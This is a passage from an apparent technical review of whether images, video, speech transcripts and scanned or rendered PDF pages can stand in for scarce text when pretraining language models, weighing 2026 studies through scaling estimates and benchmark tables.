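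Redundant data can still be useful, but the number of bytes, before or after compression, doesn't measure how much a model can learn from the data. That depends on how many different patterns the data contain.

To improve language ability, the patterns must also help with text. Children born blind learn to speak, so people don't need visual data for language. LeCun acknowledged in the post that people can become intelligent without sight, and said touch also carries a great deal of data. His main claim, that machines need rich sensory data to reach human-level intelligence, is about understanding the physical world. It could be true even if a visual token were worth nothing in text.

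## What happens to language ability when images and video are added

Four studies from 2026 measured how language ability changes when a model also learns from images or video. In each, researchers trained models from scratch with and without visual data, then tested them on text alone. Adding raw video left text loss almost unchanged. Adding captioned images raised or lowered it slightly, depending on the study. Images also improved answers to text-only spatial questions.

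### Raw video and captioned images

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text from DCLM, a large filtered collection of web pages. They trained three others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal data was raw video for the first, captioned web images from MetaCLIP for the second, and both of these plus video labelled with actions for the third. They then measured each model's perplexity on DCLM pages held back from training and on Notes, an internal collection that is less like the training text.

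The video run had the lowest perplexity of the three mixtures on both collections. It did slightly better than the text-only model on DCLM, but all three mixtures did worse than the text-only model on Notes. The group concludes that multimodal training may bring "a minor trade-off in text generalization". The finding that video does no harm therefore applies to text that resembles the training data.

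The group describes the video run as matching the text-only one. This makes it unlikely that a video token is worth nearly as much as a text token, but leaves open whether it is worth a tenth as much or nothing. If the two were worth the same, adding 520 billion video tokens would be like doubling the text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, that would lower the loss by 0.038 and take a perplexity of 13 down to about 12.5. If a video token were worth a tenth of a text token, perplexity would fall by less than 0.1, which random differences between training runs could easily hide. These figures are approximate because the constants come from other models and data.

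The video run also used twice as much compute. The group didn't give the text-only model the same compute, for instance by making it larger, so the small gain on DCLM isn't evidence that video was a good use of the extra compute.

The model's design also affects language ability. Each layer combines attention with a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Tong and colleagues used one feed-forward block for text tokens and another for visual tokens. In a related comparison, using separate blocks lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Separate blocks protect language ability from visual training, but probably also limit what the model can carry over from video to text.

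### Why captions can make text worse

The model trained on MetaCLIP pairs had the worst text perplexity of the three mixtures. Tong and colleagues suspected that the cause was the captions rather than the images, because captions are written very differently from ordinary web pages. To measure the difference, they used a language model to turn 100,000 samples from each source into vectors, then calculated the distance between each source's average vector and DCLM's.

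The original MetaCLIP captions were closest to DCLM, at a distance of 0.196, followed by captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, at 0.215. New captions that a Qwen model had written for the MetaCLIP images were the farthest, at 0.286. The group reports that captions farther from DCLM raised perplexity more, especially on Notes. The prompt for the new captions asked for one or two dense sentences that didn't begin with "A", "An" or "The", so it's not surprising that they were unlike normal prose.

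Three sources are too few to establish a relationship, and Shutterstock and MetaCLIP differ in their images as well as their captions. Still, the explanation fits the video run, which used no captions and showed no such penalty on DCLM.

The video result is unlikely to be explained by knowledge of language that the group's default encoder, SigLIP 2, had learned from captions and passed to the model. When the group compared encoders, text perplexity was similar with every type of visual input, and the models that received raw pixels did best.

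All these effects are small, and their direction varies. In a separate series of runs at 10^21 FLOP, the dense multimodal model reached a perplexity of 13.3 on DCLM, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. With mixture-of-experts models, the multimodal model did worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. Both differences are about 2%. Changing only how training balanced the text and visual losses also raised perplexity by about 2%, from 15.06 to 15.36. Visual data therefore seem to affect text loss no more than ordinary design choices do.

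### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

Tong and colleagues also trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned Shutterstock images, except zero of both. Adding text consistently improved image generation when the amount of image data was fixed. Adding images to a fixed amount of text had little effect on language ability, with small gains on DCLM and slight losses on Notes. Going from 50 to 100 billion tokens of text would lower perplexity by about 7% under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so the image tokens were clearly worth much less than text.

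Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford found the same asymmetry in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They fixed one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion tokens of another, so the added data made up as much as 80% of the total. Their models had 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active for any one token.

Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data steadily improved the models' performance on every category of visual question. The gains were largest for questions that required outside knowledge or reading text and charts in images. The models also got better at generating images, even without a text prompt. A model that understands its prompt better would naturally score higher on prompted images, but that explanation is harder to apply to images generated without one.

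To test how image data affects language ability, the researchers kept the text at 50 billion tokens and added image-understanding data, in which a model sees an image and predicts its caption. Language benchmark scores and perplexity both got slightly worse. They then tried image-generation data, in which the model sees a caption and predicts the image. This neither helped nor hurt language ability.

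Both kinds of data came from the same collection of about 350 million Shutterstock images and captions, so the main difference was what the model had to predict. Predicting captions slightly harmed language ability, while predicting images had no effect on it. This is better evidence for Tong and colleagues' explanation than their own comparison of caption sources, because the images and captions stayed the same. The result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to replace text. The models trained on four image tokens for every text token, so if an image token were worth even a tenth of a text token, their language ability should have improved noticeably.

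### The text that image-text data can save

The most favourable evidence comes from a July 2026 study of native multimodal pretraining by Wu and colleagues. They trained models of six sizes, each on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, or up to 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token. The multimodal data combined image-text pairs from the web with documents with images among their paragraphs.

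For each mixture, they found the lowest text loss at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

L_text = E + [C_c(r)/C_text]^β

C_text is the compute spent on the text tokens alone, and r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token. E and β are the same for all mixtures, so only C_c(r) can differ. A lower C_c(r) means the model needs less text compute to reach a given loss.

At a ratio of 0.3, the model needed 89.9% as much text compute as a text-only model. Processing the multimodal tokens as well brought its total to 1.3 × 0.899, or 116.9% of the text-only compute. Wu and colleagues treat the extra 16.9% as the compute needed to include visual data, and note that it is less than the extra 30% a developer would use by keeping the same model and text and simply adding the multimodal tokens. For a developer short of text, though, the useful result is the lower text requirement.

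The paper doesn't calculate a text-equivalent value, but its figures allow a rough one:

1. The required text compute at a ratio of 0.3 is 0.899 of the reference.
2. In these models, the best number of text tokens grows with compute to the power 0.35, and 0.899^0.35 is about 0.963. The model therefore needs 3.7% less text.
3. It uses 0.3 multimodal tokens for each remaining text token, or 0.3 × 0.963 = 0.289 per original text token.
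4. Each multimodal token therefore replaces 0.037/0.289, or about 0.13 text tokens.

The last two columns of this table use the same arithmetic and are not results from the paper:

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text compute needed | Increase in total compute | Text saved | Text tokens replaced by each multimodal token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 91.5% | 9.8% | 3.1% | 0.16 |
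| 0.3 | 89.9% | 16.9% | 3.7% | 0.13 |

Each additional multimodal token replaces less text as the ratio rises. Between ratios of 0.2 and 0.3, each one replaced only about 0.06 text tokens. If that decline continued, a very large supply of images would add little.

The calculation assumes that the developer also shrinks the model by about 7% to suit the smaller budget, but the definition of text-equivalent value keeps model size fixed. Near the compute-optimal point, a small percentage change in text affects the loss about as much as the same percentage change in model size. If the model stays the same size, the text needed could therefore fall by about 10%, and each multimodal token would replace about 0.37 text tokens. This higher figure is less certain because Wu and colleagues warn that their fit doesn't guarantee the same loss at a fixed model size.

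Both figures also depend on very small differences in loss. *More Than Seeing*, the October study discussed below, used the same range of model sizes and found a β of 0.198 for plain text. With that exponent, a 10% saving in compute corresponds to a 2% difference in the reducible part of the loss, so a small error in the fitted curves would change the text-equivalent value considerably.

### Checking the estimate against benchmarks

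Wu and colleagues also tested their models on 16 text benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. All the models in this table had 250 billion text tokens, and the scores are average percentages:

| Active parameters | Text only | 25 billion multimodal tokens | 50 billion | 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
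| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.2 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |

At four of the six sizes, the model with the most multimodal data scored slightly lower than the text-only one. The largest model gained 1.3 points, but its results varied greatly between tests. It gained 5.6 points on one programming benchmark and lost 4.1 on a set of difficult reasoning problems. By comparison, increasing the text-only model from 874 million to 3 billion active parameters added 7.5 points.

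The largest model's scores during training give another rough estimate of the text-equivalent value. After 250 billion tokens, about 192 billion of them text and 58 billion multimodal, the model with the 0.3 ratio scored 44.4. Interpolating between the text-only model's scores suggests that the text-only model reached 44.4 after about 229 billion tokens. The 58 billion multimodal tokens were therefore equivalent to about 37 billion text tokens, or 0.64 text tokens each.

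This estimate is even less reliable than the ones from loss, because a half-point change in the average score would shift it by about 0.5. The smaller models' combined results suggest a value close to zero. The gains are too irregular to conclude that the value rises with model size. With 75 billion multimodal tokens, the model with 590 million active parameters gained 0.7 points, but the next largest lost 0.6.

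Even a value of 0.64 wouldn't make multimodal data an efficient way to save text. The comparison described at the start of this reference requires a run that spends the extra compute in another way, such as on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that, near the compute-optimal point, a model about 4% larger makes up for a 3.7% cut in text and raises total compute by less than 0.1%. With multimodal data at a ratio of 0.3, the same saving in text takes 16.9% more compute. Saving a few percent of text is therefore not a good reason to train on images, though developers may have other good reasons, such as wanting a model that can answer questions about them.

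### Words or pixels

The multimodal tokens in these estimates include words as well as image patches. If each of those words were worth as much as a word of ordinary text, words making up just 13% of the multimodal data would explain a value of 0.13 on their own. A 512 × 512 image cut into patches of 32 × 32 pixels gives 256 tokens, so a caption of 38 tokens would reach that share. Documents with images among their paragraphs often have far more text per image.

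In *More Than Seeing* (October 2026), Wu and colleagues directly tested what the pixels contribute. They used the pairs of models described earlier, in which both models trained on the same text but one received real images and the other received blank vectors. Every model trained on the full 75 billion multimodal tokens.

The models trained with real images had almost the same loss on plain text as those trained with blank ones. At matched model sizes and compute, the difference ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, where a positive number means that the blank-image models had a higher loss and so the images helped. The average, −0.006%, very slightly favored the blank-image models but is effectively zero. The fitted curves for the two groups also had the same exponent, and the loss they approached at very high compute was 1.829 with real images and 1.831 with blank ones.

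Assuming a typical text loss of 2.3, the average difference corresponds to about 0.15% of the compute, compared with the 10% saving the July study found. Even the largest difference in favour of images corresponds to about 3%. Most or all of the July saving must therefore come from something that remained when the images were blank.

The lower loss most likely comes from the words in the multimodal data, but the training schedule may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues used the same number of tokens, about 8.4 million, in every training step, so a run with 75 billion extra tokens had about 38,700 steps instead of 29,800. This spread the same plain text over more steps, with less of it in each, which can lower the loss without any new information. The blank-image models also had the longer schedule, so the comparison in *More Than Seeing* can't separate its effect from that of the words.

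Adding images did not affect general language ability either. At every size, models trained with and without images had similar average scores across 15 text benchmarks. The largest model did better with images in programming, general understanding and commonsense reasoning, but not by enough to make its overall average clearly different.

The estimate of 0.13 text tokens should therefore not be applied to pixels, let alone to YouTube videos. The best estimate of a pixel token's value in these experiments is zero, measured by loss on plain text. But these models learned only to predict words, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from predicting video frames, as Tong and colleagues' models learned to do.

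### Why the studies disagree about image-text data

Tong and colleagues found that image-text pairs made text perplexity worse, while Wu and colleagues found that a mixture containing such pairs reduced the amount of text a model needs. If words rather than pixels explain the July result, the findings probably differ because the two groups added different text.

Tong and colleagues used only pairs of images and captions, and they list the lack of web documents with images among the paragraphs as a limitation of their study. The Tencent group also used such documents. Their text is ordinary prose, so training on it should help with other prose, just as adding more web pages would.

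Tong and colleagues also used a much higher proportion of multimodal data, adding one multimodal token for each text token, while the other group added at most 0.3. A model can probably learn an unfamiliar style of writing from a small share of its data without much effect on the rest of its learning, but at equal proportions captions take up far more of its training. In the July study, each further addition saved less text, which fits this explanation.

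*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used even higher proportions of image data. Perplexity rose slightly when 200 billion image-understanding tokens were added to the original 50 billion text tokens. At the July study's rate of 0.13 text tokens per image-understanding token, this would have been like adding 26 billion text tokens, which would have lowered perplexity by about 4.5% according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The July rate therefore doesn't carry over to a mixture dominated by stock-photo captions.

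The measurements differ as well. Tong and colleagues measured perplexity on text outside the training data, while the Tencent group used training loss. Training loss is a reasonable measure when a model sees each token about once, but it doesn't test unfamiliar kinds of text, where Tong and colleagues found the most harm. The Tong models also learned to predict visual features, while the Tencent models predicted only words.

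Nobody has yet isolated these differences in a single set of experiments. A useful test would repeat Tong and colleagues' MetaCLIP run with blank images. If perplexity were just as bad, the captions would be the cause. Another test would replace the pairs with the text of web documents, leaving out the images. If that produced the same saving as in the July study, developers could get the benefit from the text alone, without processing the images.

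### Spatial reasoning without pictures

Training on visual data did improve one language ability, reasoning about space. Wu and colleagues found this in July using the text-only part of SpatialEval, a benchmark that describes mazes and maps in words and asks questions about them. Their largest model scored 36.0% after training on text alone and 41.4% after training with 75 billion multimodal tokens.

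According to their paper, the advantage grows with model size, but the growth is not steady. From the smallest model to the largest, the differences were −0.3, 2.3, 6.0, 9.1, 0.4 and 5.5 points. The benchmark is also noisy. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens and then fell to 36.0% by the end of training, a drop nearly as large as the gain from multimodal data. The gain could also have come from the words in captions, which often describe where things are.

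*More Than Seeing* provides better evidence because both models in each pair trained on the same captions, one with real images and the other with blank ones. Wu and colleagues tested the models on 15 spatial benchmarks in six groups, using text-only input. With 3 billion active parameters, the real-image model averaged 44.25% and the blank-image model averaged 39.87%. Apart from chance differences between the two runs, the 4.4-point gain must come from the images.

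Adding images affected the average score less than increasing model size did. Without images, the score rose from 15.10% for the smallest model to 39.87% for the largest. The effect of images varied between models. They raised the score by 0.3 points for the smallest model, 3.6 for the next smallest and about 1.2 for the models with 590 million and 874 million active parameters, but slightly lowered it for the model with 340 million.

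The benefit of images also depended on the type of problem. Averaged over the training of the largest model, images added 2.9 points on locating objects, 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on planning. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average differences were within 0.6 points of zero, although the model with images was ahead in all six groups at the end of training. Wu and colleagues suggest that images help most when a problem requires the model to keep track of an arrangement or update it over several steps, while for the other groups a model may rely on rules and facts learned from text. They present this as an interpretation, since the categories overlap and they didn't examine the mechanism inside the model.

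The planning problems came from Blocksworld, in which the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The model can move only one block at a time, and only if no other block is on top of it. A single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The largest model solved 27.6% of the problems after training with images and 21.0% after training with blanks.

Most of that difference came from short problems. The model trained on images solved 67.5% of problems with three or four blocks, and the overall scores imply that the other model solved about 50%. On problems with five to twelve blocks, the image-trained model solved 16.6% and the other 13.0%. No image-trained model with 590 million active parameters or fewer solved any of these longer problems.

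The two models also failed in different ways. The one trained on blanks produced 1,121 legal plans that didn't reach the goal, compared with 523 for the other. Nearly three-quarters of those plans were shorter than any possible solution. The model trained on images broke the rules in 882 answers, compared with 427 for the other, typically by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. Learning from images may have helped the model work out the overall arrangement without teaching it to check each move.

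These gains are compatible with an unchanged text loss. Text loss averages over every kind of writing, and descriptions of mazes and stacked blocks are probably a tiny part of that writing. A model could improve a lot on those passages without visibly changing the average. The text-equivalent value of images is therefore close to zero for predicting web text in general and positive for some spatial problems. We can't say how many extra words would produce the same spatial gain, because Wu and colleagues didn't train the blank-image model on additional text.

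### Substitution when text is scarce

None of these experiments involved a shortage of text, which is what would make developers want a substitute. In their main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion active parameters on 520 billion text tokens, or about 350 per active parameter. In the July study by Wu and colleagues, the largest model had 83 text tokens per active parameter and the smallest had about 3,500. These models had plenty of text for their size, so even additional good-quality text would have brought only modest gains.

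*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* comes closest to testing whether visual data can replace scarce text. It used 50 billion text tokens, or 33 per active parameter, and up to four times as much visual data. Adding image-understanding data made language ability worse, while adding image-generation data had little effect. But the researchers used captioned images rather than video, and they didn't repeat any text, which a developer with no new text would do.

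A direct test would apply the comparison described earlier to a limited set of text, perhaps 10 billion tokens, repeated for many passes. One model would train only on this text, and another would train on the same text plus raw video. Control runs would use the extra compute for more passes over the text or for a larger model. Further runs with known amounts of new text would show how many tokens of new text the video could replace.

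Video could look better in such a test than it has so far, because the alternative is repeated text, which Muennighoff and colleagues found gradually loses its value. A second task might also make a model slower to memorise the repeated passages. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas whose title states that visual grounding helps models learn word meanings when data are limited. But learning word meanings is only a small part of predicting text, and a model with little text may also be less able to connect what it sees to language.

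These results still need to be checked at a larger scale. The largest models had 3 billion active parameters in the Tencent studies and 1.5 billion in Tong and colleagues' main comparison. The 520 billion text tokens in that comparison are 1.6% of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. Spatial ability and average benchmark scores both improved most clearly in the Tencent group's largest model, so some benefit may appear only in larger models. There is no evidence of this in text loss, on which real images had a near-zero effect throughout the range that Wu and colleagues tested.

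## Recovering text from speech, captions and page images

Training on images reduced the amount of text that Wu and colleagues' July models needed, but most of that reduction probably came from the words around the pictures. Developers can collect such words without training a language model on pixels. Speech recognition transcribes speech, and optical character recognition (OCR) extracts text from slides, scanned books and PDFs.

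### How much text speech would give

Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI, is a common transcription tool. It splits a recording into 30-second pieces and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time. It then predicts the words one token at a time. Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Whisper can repeat or invent phrases during long silences, so developers have to filter the transcripts as well as the videos.

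At the earlier rate of 12,000 tokens for an hour of unbroken talk, a million hours gives about 12 billion. Ten years of YouTube uploads would therefore give at most about 32 trillion tokens, and only if someone spoke in every second of every video. (The 28 trillion in the earlier table comes from rounding speech down to 3 tokens a second.)

That maximum is about a tenth of the effective stock of text. But it is unfiltered, so it is fairer to compare it with the 510 trillion unfiltered tokens on the indexed web, to which speech would add 6%. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year again, the extra text would postpone the shortage by about 25 days. If they stayed at their recent size, it would be enough for roughly one training set like DeepSeek-V4's. The real amount must be much smaller, because many videos contain only music or game sounds. Even at the maximum, if developers kept 10% to 40%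 of the text, as they might with web text, 3 to 13 trillion tokens would remain.

The best-known attempt to recover training text from speech is OpenAI's. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that the company had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. According to ITC.ua's account of the same report, OpenAI had run out of useful data in 2021 and also discussed transcribing podcasts and audiobooks. 9to5Google's *OpenAI used YouTube videos to train GPT-4 against platform rules* adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped choose the videos. Days before the report, YouTube's chief executive had said that such transcription would be a "clear violation" of its policies.

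A million hours of transcripts would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 a year after GPT-4 came out. If the account is right, OpenAI probably wanted the transcripts for something other than their volume, perhaps for conversation and spoken explanation, which are rarer on ordinary web pages. The news accounts don't establish what the transcripts did for GPT-4.

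Openly licensed speech is scarcer still. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes Whisper transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Its developers picked more than 2,000 channels by hand because many YouTube users put open licences on material they don't own. The videos total over 470,000 hours, about 0.02% of YouTube. At 12,000 tokens an hour, the transcripts would come to 5.6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the collection.

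Speech could matter more for languages in which people write little online. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) tested transcription of YouTube audio in Hausa and in Fongbe, a West African tonal language whose spelling marks tone with accents. Human raters gave 50 Hausa transcripts an average score of 57.4 out of 100 and 50 Fongbe transcripts an average of 36.5. Yet 12 hours of training data had been enough to reach a word error rate of 9.48% on curated recordings. Accuracy on curated recordings is a poor guide to accuracy on YouTube, and much of the text recovered from speech in these languages isn't yet good enough to use.

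### Turning lessons into text and pictures

Lectures are a richer source than typical uploads because the speaker explains something and often writes it down as well. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025), a study from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, describes how to turn them into training data:

1. A language model listed 3,915 topics in six subjects, including mathematics, physics and computer science. The researchers searched YouTube for each topic and took the top 50 results. After removing duplicates and unsuitable videos, they had 159,565.
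2. Whisper transcribed the audio. Simple rules removed videos that were very short, nearly silent or not in English. A language model then read the transcripts and rejected those that were off topic, mostly filler or badly transcribed. About 75,000 videos remained, with a total length of 22,697 hours.
3. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, rewrote the transcripts as fluent prose. Its instructions were to keep the original meaning.
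4. The researchers cut the videos into clips of 10 to 20 seconds and kept a frame only if it differed clearly from the last one they had kept. They ran OCR on these frames and dropped text that was nearly the same as in the frame before.
5. They then arranged the frames, the on-screen text and the speech in order of time.

The result contains 259 million tokens of speech and 500 million tokens of on-screen text, or about 11,400 spoken tokens and 22,000 on-screen tokens per hour. The speech rate is close to the 12,000 assumed above. A transcript alone would miss about two-thirds of the text in these lessons, although some of the on-screen text may repeat as a slide or blackboard fills up. At this combined rate, a trillion tokens would take 30 million hours of similar lessons. That equals 1.2% of all the video on YouTube, but nobody has shown that YouTube has that many hours of such lessons.

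The researchers further trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that processes text and images, on 610,000 samples from the lessons. They trained other copies on the same number of samples from OBELICS and MMC4, two collections of web pages with images. On seven sets of questions about images, with one solved example in each prompt, the copy trained on the lessons averaged 31.1% and the copy trained on OBELICS averaged 22.8%.

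The comparison used equal numbers of samples, but the lesson samples contained more data, averaging 1,297 text tokens and 10.7 images, compared with 816 and 2.5 in OBELICS. The gains were smaller for Idefics2-8B, a stronger model that had already trained on OBELICS. On its five tests, training on the lessons beat further training on OBELICS by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Since all these tests include images, they don't show whether the lessons would help a text-only model.

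### What the captioning model adds

Much of LLaVA's gain depended on rewriting the transcripts. With raw transcripts, its average fell from 31.1% to 26.2%, which cut the advantage over OBELICS from 8.3 points to 3.4. The rewriting model was ten times as large as the model being trained.

That is an upper limit on what the larger model's own knowledge contributed, because rewriting also removed hesitations and half-finished sentences. The model may have used its knowledge to correct errors or fill in steps that the lecturer skipped. Rewriting the OBELICS pages with the same model would show how much web pages gain from rewriting.

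The researchers concluded that raw transcripts harm language ability because they are so unlike normal prose. The dataset's perplexity was 16.86 with raw transcripts and 13.92 after rewriting, compared with 11.27 for OBELICS. But on-screen text, such as lists of formulas, is also unlike normal prose, and it evidently helped the model. Leaving it out lowered perplexity further, to 12.7, but also lowered the model's score by 2.3 points.

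Descriptions that a model writes from video frames depend even more on the writer. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) describes a set of 45 million sequences of video frames and text. Its developers sampled about four frames from each clip and used a small vision-language model to describe what changed between consecutive frames. A large model would have been too expensive to run on that much video, so they had trained the small model to imitate a limited number of the large model's outputs. Each description therefore combines what happened in the clip with what the large model had learned elsewhere.

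Neither study reports how much of the gain comes from the captioner's own knowledge. A researcher could estimate this by having the same captioner write text of the same length from only each video's title, then training a second model on that text. If the model trained on the real captions did better, the difference would come from the footage. A small model can learn a lot from a stronger captioner, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger captioner to use, so only the information from the footage would be new to that model.

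### PDFs and scanned pages

So far, documents have supplied much more open text than speech has. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had "effectively exhausted" the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl while building its earlier datasets. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how the company then turned to the PDFs in the same archive. The resulting dataset has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to the PDF Association, an industry body. That is 250 times the text that a million hours of speech would give, but only a tenth of DeepSeek-V4's training set.

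Not all of this adds to the estimated stock. Google indexes PDFs as well as web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 510 trillion tokens probably covers many of the same documents. But developers can now use text that was already online but hard to extract. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, which is filtered to select educational documents, keeps just over 350 billion tokens, or 12%. The PDF Association complains that the team overlooked information that software can read directly from some PDFs, such as tags that mark headings and notes attached to the page.

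Scanned pages could add text that isn't online in any readable form, and OCR is fast enough to process them in bulk. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) reports that its model can read 33 million pages a day on 160 graphics processors. At that speed, a million books of 300 pages would take nine days. At 300 words a page, those books would yield about 110 billion tokens, so it would take 27 million such books to match FinePDFs. Finding books that aren't already in training sets, scanning them and getting permission would surely take longer than running OCR on them.

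OCR accuracy also depends on the type of content. Wei and colleagues measured edit distance, the share of a text that must be changed to correct it. In one of the model's high-resolution settings, it was 0.043 for English prose but 0.269 for formulas in the same documents. OCR can therefore damage the mathematics in a science paper while keeping the sentences nearly intact.

### Training on the page instead of its text

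*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided that damage by training language models on pictures of the pages. The study, led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared this method with training on text extracted from the same scientific PDFs.

The objective is a form of the latent prediction described earlier, in which the target, or next visual latent, is the vector for the next part of the page:

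1. An encoder turns the page into vectors. In the Qwen 3.5 version, each vector covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The encoder's parameters stay fixed, so the targets don't change during training.
2. A program discards blank areas and puts the remaining vectors in order, from left to right and top to bottom.
3. The language model processes the vectors so far and predicts the next one.
4. The loss measures how well the prediction picks out the correct vector from the others in the same batch of training data.

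For one prediction, the loss is:

loss = −log [exp(cos(û, u)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(û, u_j)/τ)]

Here û is the prediction, u is the correct next vector, and the sum runs over all candidate vectors u_j in the batch, including u. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ was 0.07, which makes the test strict by magnifying differences in cosine. If the prediction has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct vector and 0.5 with a wrong one, the correct vector gets about 300 times as much weight as the wrong one. A prediction that resembles every vector equally would score badly.

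The group trained on the usual text-prediction loss plus this visual loss, which had a weight of 0.1 in the Qwen 3.5 runs. When they also added a decoder that rebuilt the page's pixels, training took about 1.4 times as long and the benchmark results were about the same, so predicting latents seems to have been enough.

Both methods started from finished models and used about 100 billion tokens of other text. The text runs added 80 billion tokens that a program had extracted from the PDFs, while the visual runs added 20 billion visual tokens from the same pages. All the models had the same fine-tuning on example answers before the tests. The scores below are percentages on four text-only benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and HLE is a set of very hard expert questions.

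| Model | PDFs used as | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | no further pretraining | 82.31 | 77.84 | 81.56 | 14.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | extracted text | 83.91 | 76.24 | 89.58 | 15.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 | page images | 85.09 | 79.29 | 90.21 | 16.67 |
| Qwen 3 | no further pretraining | 81.21 | 75.06 | 75.44 | 10.59 |
| Qwen 3 | extracted text | 81.52 | 74.94 | 74.99 | 11.39 |
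| Qwen 3 | page images | 81.94 | 77.08 | 76.98 | 11.77 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | no further pretraining | 47.24 | 27.46 | 8.02 | 6.41 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | extracted text | 50.60 | 30.24 | 13.75 | 6.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | page images | 51.52 | 33.08 | 18.54 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | no further pretraining | 59.48 | 39.71 | 24.17 | 6.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | extracted text | 60.64 | 43.88 | 23.65 | 6.79 |
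| Llama 3.1 | page images | 62.77 | 47.10 | 24.27 | 7.17 |

Page images beat extracted text in all 16 comparisons, with a quarter as many tokens for the PDFs. This is the strongest evidence so far that training on visual data can improve language ability. Taken at face value, each visual token replaced at least four text tokens, whereas the photographs and web images in *More Than Seeing* did almost nothing to reduce text loss. But page images contain the text of the page, unlike most photographs.

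The group's explanation is that extraction loses figures, equations and layout, and its other tests support this. When the group sorted test examples by how much visual structure they contained, training on page images and training on extracted text worked equally well for the text-heavy ones. The advantage of page images grew with the number of figures, equations and tables. On ChartQAPro, a set of questions about charts, the Qwen 3.5 model scored 57.99% before this training, 61.80% after training on page images and 56.42% after training on extracted text.

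The size of the effect on text-only questions is uncertain because the differences are small and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 3.05-point gap on Qwen 3.5 amounts to about six of them. More than half of that gap arose because training on extracted text lowered the model's score by 1.6 points, while training on page images raised it by only 1.45.

The study doesn't include a run on the 100 billion tokens of other text alone, which would have shown whether the page images helped or the extracted text did harm. The published settings also don't match the stated token totals. Twelve thousand training steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 32,768 text tokens, would process about 400 billion text tokens, far more than the 180 billion stated for the text run and the 120 billion for the visual one. If both runs had the same number of text steps, the visual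 run could have spent all of them on the other text, while the text run had to split them between that text and the text extracted from the PDFs.

The baseline scores are also inconsistent. The comparison with the pixel decoder appears to use Qwen 3 again, since several of its scores are identical to those in the main results. Yet the starting model's GPQA score is 69.57% in this comparison and 75.06% in the main results. This 5.5-point difference is larger than any GPQA gap between page images and extracted text.

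Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it doesn't show that a model can learn language from pictures instead of text. Before this experiment, Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion text tokens, about 1,800 times the number of visual tokens. The encoder for Qwen 3.5 came from an existing vision-language model, so its vectors already reflected training on images and text. The group says the method complements text pretraining and isn't independent of it, and leaves open whether the method would work on natural images or video.

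For a developer short of text, the main limitation is that both runs used the same documents. Page images give the model new information by recovering figures and equations that text extraction discarded, but they don't add new papers. Training on them may amount to a better repeat pass through the same PDFs, and the effective stock already counts repeat passes. A run that trained on both the extracted text and the page images would show whether the two together are more useful than either alone.

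The same laboratory has since used the method on a much larger scale. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a scientific model with 397 billion parameters, describes visual pretraining on scientific pages as one of several training stages. For a separate set of mixed text and images, the developers kept a page only if its figures, tables and equations helped an existing model predict the text, lowering perplexity by more than a set amount. This removes decorative pictures, but it also favours figures that repeat the text over figures that add facts of their own. The model's benchmark scores reflect every stage of its training, so they can't show how much the page images contributed.

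### Text stored as images

Some developers convert text into images because one visual token can represent the content of several text tokens. This adds no new text to the training data, but it could reduce the computation needed to process long documents. It also helps show how much text a visual token can represent.

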